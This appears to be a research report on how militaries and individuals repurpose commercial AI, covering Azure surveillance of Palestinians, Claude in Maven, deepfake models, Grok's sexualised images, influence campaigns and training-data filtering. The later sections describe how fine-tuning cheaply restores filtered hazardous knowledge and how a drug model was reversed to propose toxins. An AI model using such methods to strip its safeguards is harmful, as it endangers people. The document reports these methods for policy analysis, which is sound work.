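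Microsoft (2025) said in May 2025 that it had reviewed the matter, hired an outside firm and interviewed dozens of employees. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, noted that Microsoft neither named the firm nor published its report. The company also wouldn't tell them whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military during the review.

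Less than three months later, on 6 August, *The Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Unit 8200. They interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and *The Guardian* obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit was using a separate, customised area of Azure to store the phone calls of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

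Unit 8200 had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. More storage made a different kind of surveillance possible. Once the unit kept everybody's calls, an officer who became interested in a man could listen to what he had said before anyone suspected him. One officer who had served in the West Bank said that when soldiers needed to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Three intelligence sources said the unit had also used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza.

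Several sources defended the project, saying it had saved Israeli lives because it could pick up a caller who said he wanted to become a martyr. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the unit when the project began, had become interested in monitoring the whole population after a wave of stabbings in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services. A list of known suspects couldn't have helped much against such attackers.

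The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli army kept 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The public doesn't know how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, since dozens of other Israeli units also bought Microsoft's services.

The investigation's sources and Microsoft disagree about what the company's leaders knew. Sariel met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in late 2021 and, according to the investigation, won his support for the customised area. Microsoft says that Nadella attended for ten minutes, that the meeting was about cybersecurity, and that the company never knew of any surveillance of civilians. After the investigation was published, the Israeli army denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. Microsoft's findings soon contradicted part of that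 statement.

### What Microsoft withdrew and what it kept supplying

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the press reports, including the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so it disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions of a ministry unit that Smith did not name.

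Microsoft continued to supply cybersecurity and, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), Office and Windows licences. A spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees who had protested against the contracts, called the decision "significant and unprecedented". SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services* (2025) reports that the spokesperson also complained that most of the military contract remained.

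The decision probably did little to stop the surveillance, because Microsoft could refuse to store the archive of calls but couldn't make the army delete it. *The Guardian* reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the newspaper published its investigation, and that Unit 8200 planned to move the calls to Amazon Web Services.

It is uncertain how much Microsoft had added in the first place. Some sources said Israel's military servers could not hold so much material, but one said buying servers would have cost far less than using Microsoft's. If that source is right, the army could have built a similar archive without Microsoft, though perhaps more slowly.

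The army also has suppliers that may be harder to pressure. Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government and military since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. They agreed to build data centres in Israel, which was meant to keep government and security data out of reach of foreign regulators. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that laws in France and Germany, which make companies check their supply chains for human rights abuses, might force a cloud provider to restrict its services. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked both companies how they were keeping their human rights promises. EFF says neither gave a substantive answer.

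### Why Microsoft had not noticed

Microsoft's main explanation is customer privacy. It does not read what customers store, and neither its staff nor its lawyers opened the Israeli files during the investigation. A hospital or law firm would be unlikely to trust its records to a company that read them. Microsoft also can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what they do on another company's cloud. Smith thanked *The Guardian* because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

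Privacy explains why Microsoft could not confirm that the files were phone calls, but doesn't fully explain why the company saw no warning signs. Microsoft acted on evidence from its own bills, emails and internal documents, which its first review could also have examined. By August, journalists had told the company which unit, country and kind of data to look for.

Some Microsoft employees in Israel may have known more than headquarters did. Its engineers worked with Unit 8200 every day on the customised area, and some had served in the unit. An intelligence source said nobody was supposed to tell the managers of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary what the data was. But the unit had told the managers it had run out of space and that the files were audio, and the source thought the rest was obvious.

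According to the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, as summarised by The Decoder, Microsoft investigated whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and Microsoft temporarily put its French subsidiary in charge. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the inquiry in June 2026, does not mention his departure.

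In the summary, Microsoft promises stricter human rights checks before it signs national-security contracts, and regular reviews when a project or the political situation changes. It will also look at how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments, who may know things about a customer that the law forbids them to tell their managers. Staff can now report concerns anonymously through a new channel.

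Checks before a contract seem the most promising of these, because Microsoft can ask a customer what it plans to store without opening any files. Once the contract is signed, the company will still depend on employees or outsiders to notice misuse. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, points out that outside journalism prompted Microsoft to act, although its own employees had been protesting.

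### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have object-recognition software search drone video for militants' hideouts. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over the work. Claude, a general-purpose product, later became part of Maven, which had been a military project from the beginning.

The Maven Smart System now proposes targets, matches them with weapons and assesses the damage after a strike, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. CENTCOM is US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Maven combines classified databases with satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and public material that may include social media posts.

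Normally, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A specialist chooses a weapon for each target, and a lawyer advises the commander on the likely consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan and finally into orders for aircraft and ships. Maven speeds up at least some of these stages. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems and can now select a target and a plan for attacking it by clicking on one screen (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target, so Maven is a decision-support system.

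### What Claude added

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. It became part of Maven in late 2024, and Anthropic also makes a version for defence customers, so the company knew that armed forces would use Claude.

Published accounts differ on what Claude did there. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that it quickly scanned and summarised documents. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not itself recommend targets. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage are older than large language models, so Maven could work without Claude. But Klare says commanders can use the combined system to list targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance.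 The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war.

Some of this disagreement may be about words. If an officer asks for every radar station in a province, Claude might turn the request into a database search, which another program runs, and then summarise the results. The officer could reasonably say Claude had suggested the list, while an engineer would say it came from the database. No public record shows how often Maven worked this way.

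The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary in *Foreign Policy In Focus*, reports that Maven supported almost all the American strikes.

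A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but planners had prepared many of them long before, so that rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each one. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI tools helped commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory.

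Even the US military may not be able to say which strikes relied on AI. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, asked about a man who died after American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A military spokesperson replied that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from 156, including 120 children, to at least 175. Many people suspected Claude, because the press had reported that the US military used it in its capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had become public only days before the strike. In *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, Channel 4 News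 asked whether the mistake was human or came from Anthropic's software.

Most of the evidence made public since then points to outdated intelligence. The school building had been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, a change the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed. A *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said the base had probably come from a target list the United States had compiled over decades. If so, Claude did not discover the target, and the mistake may predate Claude's use in Maven.

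People had several chances to catch the error. Years before the strike, an analyst recorded changes at a site in Minab. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the relevant databases were not connected, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for software to compare new and old satellite images, but nobody has established whether they did.

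Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since comparing images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software designed to look for changes, but software that only reads the old database would repeat the error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such accidents often begin with false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can make these accidents happen faster. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent harm to civilians, "so they don't get them".

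Some accounts partly blame the software. Klare, citing a preliminary military assessment, writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. But he quotes *The New York Times*, whose official sources thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". O'Connor cites press reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These accounts are compatible if Maven passed on an old entry and busy officers trusted it.

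Defense One infers that Maven let planners move faster than they could check their data. That may be true, but slower planning has also led to terrible mistakes. Lawfare's article on the strike mentions two American attacks that happened before Claude existed, one on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and another in August 2021 that killed ten civilians.

The military could settle more of this by publishing its inquiry. In July 2026 the investigation had been with a military command for months, and leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. No public evidence shows that Claude chose the school,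 but nobody has ruled out that Maven played a part in the strike.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic was willing to supply the Pentagon but would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Months of negotiations failed. In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security.

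One argument for the Pentagon's position is that the government, not its suppliers, should decide how the military uses their products. Congress and the courts set limits on what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove a president but have no such power over a software company. If each supplier added its own prohibitions, a commander would also have to know which tasks each program would not perform. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, made a similar point to Biesecker and colleagues, comparing Microsoft's terms for Israel to a tank manufacturer telling a country it could use the tanks only for specific reasons.

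The government also argues that restricted software might fail when soldiers depend on it. Unlike a tank, an AI model may refuse a request, and its supplier may change it with an update after delivery. Pirate Wires reports that an update had disrupted AI systems at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that this increased officials' fears about who controlled the technology. Hegseth and President Donald Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives for ideological reasons.

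Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill someone before anyone could correct it. The company also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Requiring uses to be "lawful" doesn't fully address these concerns, because a new use may be lawful only because legislators haven't considered it yet. For example, ICE officers are already scanning faces on the street, though no court has decided whether the scans are lawful.

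Anthropic accepted that the military would use Claude in war, and its two exclusions were narrow. They would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude in Maven against Iran, because a person still had to approve each target. They protected only Americans from mass surveillance, whereas Microsoft's terms cover civilians in every country.

### Two courts, two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing it for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company.

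Lin reasoned in part that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, which she wrote was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur". The Pentagon could also have stopped buying Claude without declaring Anthropic a danger to everyone else's supply chain.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim that Hegseth had retaliated against the company for its views.

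Both decisions can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws, but the judges disagreed about the government's motives. Together, the rulings lifted the wider bans but kept Anthropic shut out of military contracts. Anthropic, which says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars, said after the September ruling that it might ask the full appeals court to reconsider. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

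Anthropic's refusal had a limited effect on what the military could do. By May 2026, according to Klare, the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace Anthropic. Other suppliers have now seen that they may be replaced too if they set their own limits.

### Looser rules at OpenAI and Google

Other companies had already relaxed their rules. In early 2024 OpenAI replaced a ban on military use in its terms with permission for "national security use cases that align with our mission". In February 2025 Google removed a promise not to use its AI for weapons or surveillance, which it had made in 2018 after its employees objected to Maven. Google now says it wants AI to protect people, promote growth and support national security.

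One argument for these changes is that a blanket ban on military use also excludes cyber defence, medical planning and translating distress calls. Companies that support their own country's armed forces may also think it irresponsible to leave this work to less careful suppliers. But a promise that a company can drop by editing a web page gives weak protection to anyone relying on it, as DJI's withdrawal of geofencing also showed.

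The rules that remained were hard to apply. In February 2025 OpenAI still told customers not to use its products to develop weapons, destroy property or harm people. An army that translates a phone call with OpenAI's model does not clearly break that rule. If an analyst then uses the translation to choose a house to bomb, the model has contributed to the attack, but OpenAI may have no way of knowing. A ban on only the final act therefore still allows most of the intelligence work that precedes it.

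### Personal data inside commercial models

Usage rules also don't change what a model has already learned. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf and her AI Now colleagues Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate about dangerous AI has concentrated too much on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and has neglected the ways armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and selecting targets.

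Their argument begins with the enormous collections of text and images used to train commercial models. Much of this material is copied from the internet, and it includes names, photographs and personal details. A model can reproduce some of this information or use patterns in it to infer things about people. Khlaaf and her colleagues say that once personal data is in a model, developers cannot reliably stop it from contributing to military surveillance and targeting. People who posted about their families or jobs years ago may therefore have unknowingly helped to build a military surveillance or targeting tool.

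They also see a danger to the armed forces that buy these models. Adversaries can use the same commercial products, and someone may be able to corrupt a model by planting misleading material on the internet that it later trains on. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models and those models out of military systems.

Under that remedy, armies would need to train separate models, which would probably be less capable, and developers would have to discard or clean a great deal of useful data. There is also little public evidence of how often the danger it is meant to prevent has occurred. In the Israeli case, the personal information came from intercepted calls that the army itself supplied, and Azure's AI tools helped the army search them. Removing personal data from the models' training data would not have prevented that use.

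## How do individuals and groups turn AI models to uses their makers did not intend?

The Israeli army and the Pentagon had engineers and large budgets for fitting commercial AI into their own systems, but much smaller groups can also repurpose a model, some with only a chatbot account. They have used models to make sexual images of strangers, spread propaganda and do military research. Some of these uses have clearly hurt people. In other cases, researchers have shown only that a model can do something dangerous in a test.

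### Asking for something else, or training further

The simplest way to repurpose a model is to prompt it for something else. A language model that drafts a charity's appeal can also draft an article under a fake journalist's name, without any change to the model. Its developers trained it on such varied text that it can attempt almost any written task, so the new use costs at most the price of a subscription.

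People can also repurpose a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. The model can already produce fluent sentences or realistic pictures, so a fairly small set of new examples may be enough.

Adapting an existing model takes far less data than training a new one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They later trained the models further on 305 million tokens of specialised biology, or about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run of further training costs about $50 in rented computing.

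Maiwald and colleagues themselves worked with protein models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and teaching it a subject they had left out of its training cost at most $79. They don't give a price for the original training, but engineers commonly estimate six calculations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 3 billion parameters × 315 billion tokens = 5.7 billion trillion calculations

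At the prices Maiwald and colleagues used, that comes to about $19,000, roughly 240 times the cost of the further training. The best commercial models cost far more to build, and someone who adapts an open-weight model pays nothing toward building it.

But besides computing power, fine-tuning takes skill and suitable examples, which may be rare or secret. Some harmful projects also need things that no model provides, such as a laboratory or an audience.

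### A drug-discovery model with its goal reversed

Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, used AI to look for new medicines. Their software proposed molecules and scored each one, lowering the score if the molecule was likely to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, they changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity raised the score instead. They reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that in less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical weapons and others were new molecules.

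Nobody made or tested any of these molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, points out that the experiment showed how easily a drug designer can redirect such a search, not how poisonous the molecules would be. A predicted poison may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. Making one would still require ingredients, equipment and training in chemistry.

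Such a person could also choose a weapon that chemists have known for decades, so the 40,000 proposals added much less danger than one might expect from the number. The new structures are more worrying than the known ones, because export controls rely heavily on lists of known substances. But Urbina's team already had the model, the data and years of experience with both, and an outsider would have found the same change harder to make.

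### Sexual images of real people

A fake sexual image does harm without any further step, such as laboratory work. A woman whose colleagues pass around a realistic nude picture of her is humiliated even if everyone knows that a computer made it.

Some people make sexual images of real people by fine-tuning open-weight image generators on photographs of one person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and two colleagues at the University of Oxford found almost 35,000 publicly available models of real people, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96 percent of the models. Making a model could take as little as 15 minutes on a home computer. The download counts don't show how many sexual images people made, but many model descriptions hinted at that purpose.

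Others simply asked a hosted model for harmful content. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to users on Musk's social network, X. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had created, according to The Decoder. Users then began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

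Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which suggests about 3 million in all. In 101 of these, the person appeared to be a child, which suggests about 23,000 in all. Because the second estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, and the analysis may also have misjudged some people's ages.

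The number of people these images harmed is less clear. SpaceDaily notes that CCDH did not report how many images lacked the consent of the person shown. If a user asks for a picture of himself in swimwear, as Musk apparently did, the image counts towards the 3 million but hurts nobody. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to tens of thousands of sexualised images of women and girls made without their consent. The true number could be far higher, but nobody has published a count.

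X first acted on 8 January, limiting image creation to users who paid for certain features. The number of images then fell sharply. About a week later, X said that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still did. By then several countries had banned Grok, and authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations. Brazil gave Musk 30 days to act, according to a press report listed in the OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026).

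It is debatable whether xAI "did not intend" this use. The company had marketed Grok's permissive image-making as an attraction, and its owner drew attention to the feature with a similar picture. X could also see what was happening, because Grok ran on xAI's computers and published its pictures on X. Microsoft had to rely on journalists to learn what an Israeli unit kept in its cloud, but X did not have that excuse for waiting eight days.

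Restricting Grok leaves other tools available. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the network's problem with such images goes well beyond Grok. He also says that X blocked research into the problem by AlgorithmWatch, where he works.

### Chinese military researchers and Llama

Researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama language models, according to Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Their paper had six authors from three institutions, two of which belong to the army's leading research body. They built their model, ChatBIT, from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to give reliable information for operational decisions, according to the Reuters text in The Japan Times (2024).

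The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that the researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogues to make ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that this was tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in a model's original training, and she doubted that it had achieved much. She may be right about ChatBIT, but a small dataset doesn't prove that an adaptation has failed, because fine-tuning reuses what the model has already learned. The published reports show that the researchers built a prototype, but not that any soldier used it or that it hurt anyone.

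Meta said that military use broke its terms, but it could not withdraw a model that the researchers already had. RSIS (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, notes that such terms are hard to enforce after release. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because so many Chinese and American scientists work together (quoted in Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Withholding one model would not have changed that collaboration.

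On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. Meta argued that the success of American open models was in America's interest. Its earlier ban had mainly restricted those who respect contracts, so the American companies had stayed away while the Chinese researchers went ahead. Lifting the ban for these American users removed that imbalance, but it also meant that Meta now accepted in principle the kind of use it had forbidden.

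The Chinese army probably gained little from Llama that it could not have found elsewhere, and it would gain even less today. By October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had an open-weight model that scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading American model, on a coding test.

### ChatGPT in Russian and Iranian influence campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The operators of both used VPNs, which route a connection through another country. The Russians did so to hide their location, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia.

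The Russian campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the campaign's operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. They hired local people who wrote much of what it published and apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

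But the operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they had it write updates for their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused. In one update they said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported one such event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

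OpenAI called this the widest-reaching influence operation it had seen. It seems to have worked because somebody deceived a school and because the subject already divided Poles and Ukrainians. Generating fake material with AI was less than half of the operators' work, so they might have had much the same effect without ChatGPT.

ChatGPT mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The social media comments they generated attracted few views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such operators would have found it much harder to write convincingly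 enough for legitimate outlets.

Earlier campaigns had done less well. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* describes operations that OpenAI exposed in 2024. None of them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact, where 6 means a policy response or concrete action such as violence. In August 2026 OpenAI described another elaborate Russian campaign that appeared to have reached only small audiences.

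OpenAI wrote that both October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". OpenAI is the main source for this account, and it can see only what people do with its own models. An operator with an open-weight model could have written the same articles on a private computer, and no supplier would have had a record of them. OpenAI caught the Russian campaign partly because its operators drafted internal reports in ChatGPT, but the Iranian campaign had already been placing articles since July 2025.

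### Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skills

X, Meta and OpenAI all responded after people had begun using their models in unwelcome ways. A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill by removing the relevant material from its training data. This matters most for open-weight models, since their developers can't monitor users or close accounts after release.

Moonshot limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced the skill to security material in the model's general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both but kept the ordinary coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot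 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it did not want its open weights to push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" any further.

Moonshot then had two versions of the model attack real programs with recently disclosed flaws in a controlled environment. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the version for release solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the security material therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2-point gain the model would otherwise have made over Kimi K3.

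The effect was probably small because hacking requires many of the same skills as programming. To exploit a flaw, someone has to read code, work out what it does and write more code, and Moonshot wanted customers to have a model that was good at all of this. Propaganda would pose the same difficulty, since writing as a fake journalist takes the same skills as writing as a real one. Removal should work better when a harmful use depends on specific facts that most users never need.

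Moonshot also defends the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. But a closed model's provider can refuse requests and ban users, so an attacker may prefer a slightly weaker model that runs on his own machines. Moonshot's comparison with an open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, is more relevant. V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so K3.1 Pro may have added little to what an attacker could already download.

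Open release also has a defensive benefit. Many organisations run old software that nobody has checked for years, and Moonshot argues that an open model lets more of them find the flaws in it. The test results don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because they measure what the model can do to software in a laboratory, not how many attacks people have carried out with it.

### Other experiments with filtered training data

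O'Brien and colleagues had better results with biology. They wanted to train a language model with little knowledge of topics that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Their software first searched every training document for terms such as "pathogen". More than 90 percent of the documents passed this check, so a slower program only had to check the rest and select which to remove. This two-step method added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. In another version, they removed every document that failed the first check.

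O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of the filtering with questions about related but harmless biology, because a test of real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtering also withstood more than ten times as much further training as safeguards that developers add to a finished model.

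The filtered models still did well on questions about the missing information when they were given a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could also read it, so the model may add little. They also suggest that a provider of hosted models could make use of this weakness by training a model without the dangerous knowledge and then giving trusted researchers access to a database that contains it.

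Some developers of biological models already filter their training data. The data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for the open version of ESM3 excludes many viral proteins. To test how well filtering works, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on what a protein does. As the unfiltered models grew, their scores improved by about the same amount for viral and other proteins. The filtered models improved just as much on other proteins but only about a third as much on viral ones.

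Maiwald and colleagues report that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) also found that filtering affected larger language models more. That is encouraging, but the largest model in either study had 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. The protein results were also uneven. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, and for some other families the filtered model was barely worse than the unfiltered one.

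O'Brien and colleagues stress that their filter held up far better than earlier safeguards, but Maiwald and colleagues stress that someone with the right data could undo it for less than $100, and for less than $80 on their own largest model. Both are right, because the earlier safeguards cost almost nothing to undo. For many dangerous subjects, then, obtaining the right data may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing.

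A newer method could make it more expensive to restore knowledge that developers have filtered out of a model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical text from a language model's training data and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge while it learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been trained on filtered data. If the same ratio held for the largest protein model, the cost would rise from about $80 to about $1,600, which might deter a curious amateur but not a well-funded group.

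## Could the harmful uses have been foreseen?

Moonshot removed hacking exercises from its model's training because it expected somebody to use the model for attacks. A developer can take such a precaution only against a use it has thought of. A harmful use is foreseeable if a careful person with the information available at the time would have expected that kind of use, even without knowing who would do it, when, or on what scale.

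A forecaster might try to predict what people will do with a technology (such as dropping bombs from a camera drone), who will do it, when, how often, and with how much harm. The first is usually the easiest, because it follows from what the technology can do and what people already want, both of which are visible early. The others also depend on budgets, wars and decisions that nobody has made yet.

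The kind of harmful use also looks easy to foresee because people can describe it so loosely. "Somebody will use this for war" is true even of trucks and tinned food, so a warning deserves credit only if it was specific enough that it could have been wrong.

### A war game about consumer drones

In October 2015 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a two-day war game with military officers, academics, journalists and others. Four teams represented two major powers, a minor power and a non-state armed group. They worked through 12 scenarios using only existing technology, and referees decided the most realistic result of each move.

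In CNAS's *Game of Drones* (2016), the team playing the armed group put explosives on small commercial drones and attacked civilian, government and military targets. In one scenario it hid drones "strapped with explosives" in advance, so that it could keep attacking while its enemy watched its territory. It also used drones to correct rocket fire and to film attacks for propaganda. CNAS published the report in June, about four months before an Islamic State drone first killed anyone. Within a year, Islamic State had done most of what the players had imagined.

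The game therefore got both the kind of use and the type of actor right. Ben FitzGerald, one of the organisers, told Motherboard that weak groups gain the most from drones because they suddenly have air power. But the groups in the game were fictitious, and nobody predicted which real one would act or when. The players also expected mass casualties, whereas the Islamic State's drone bombs seem to have killed fairly few people.

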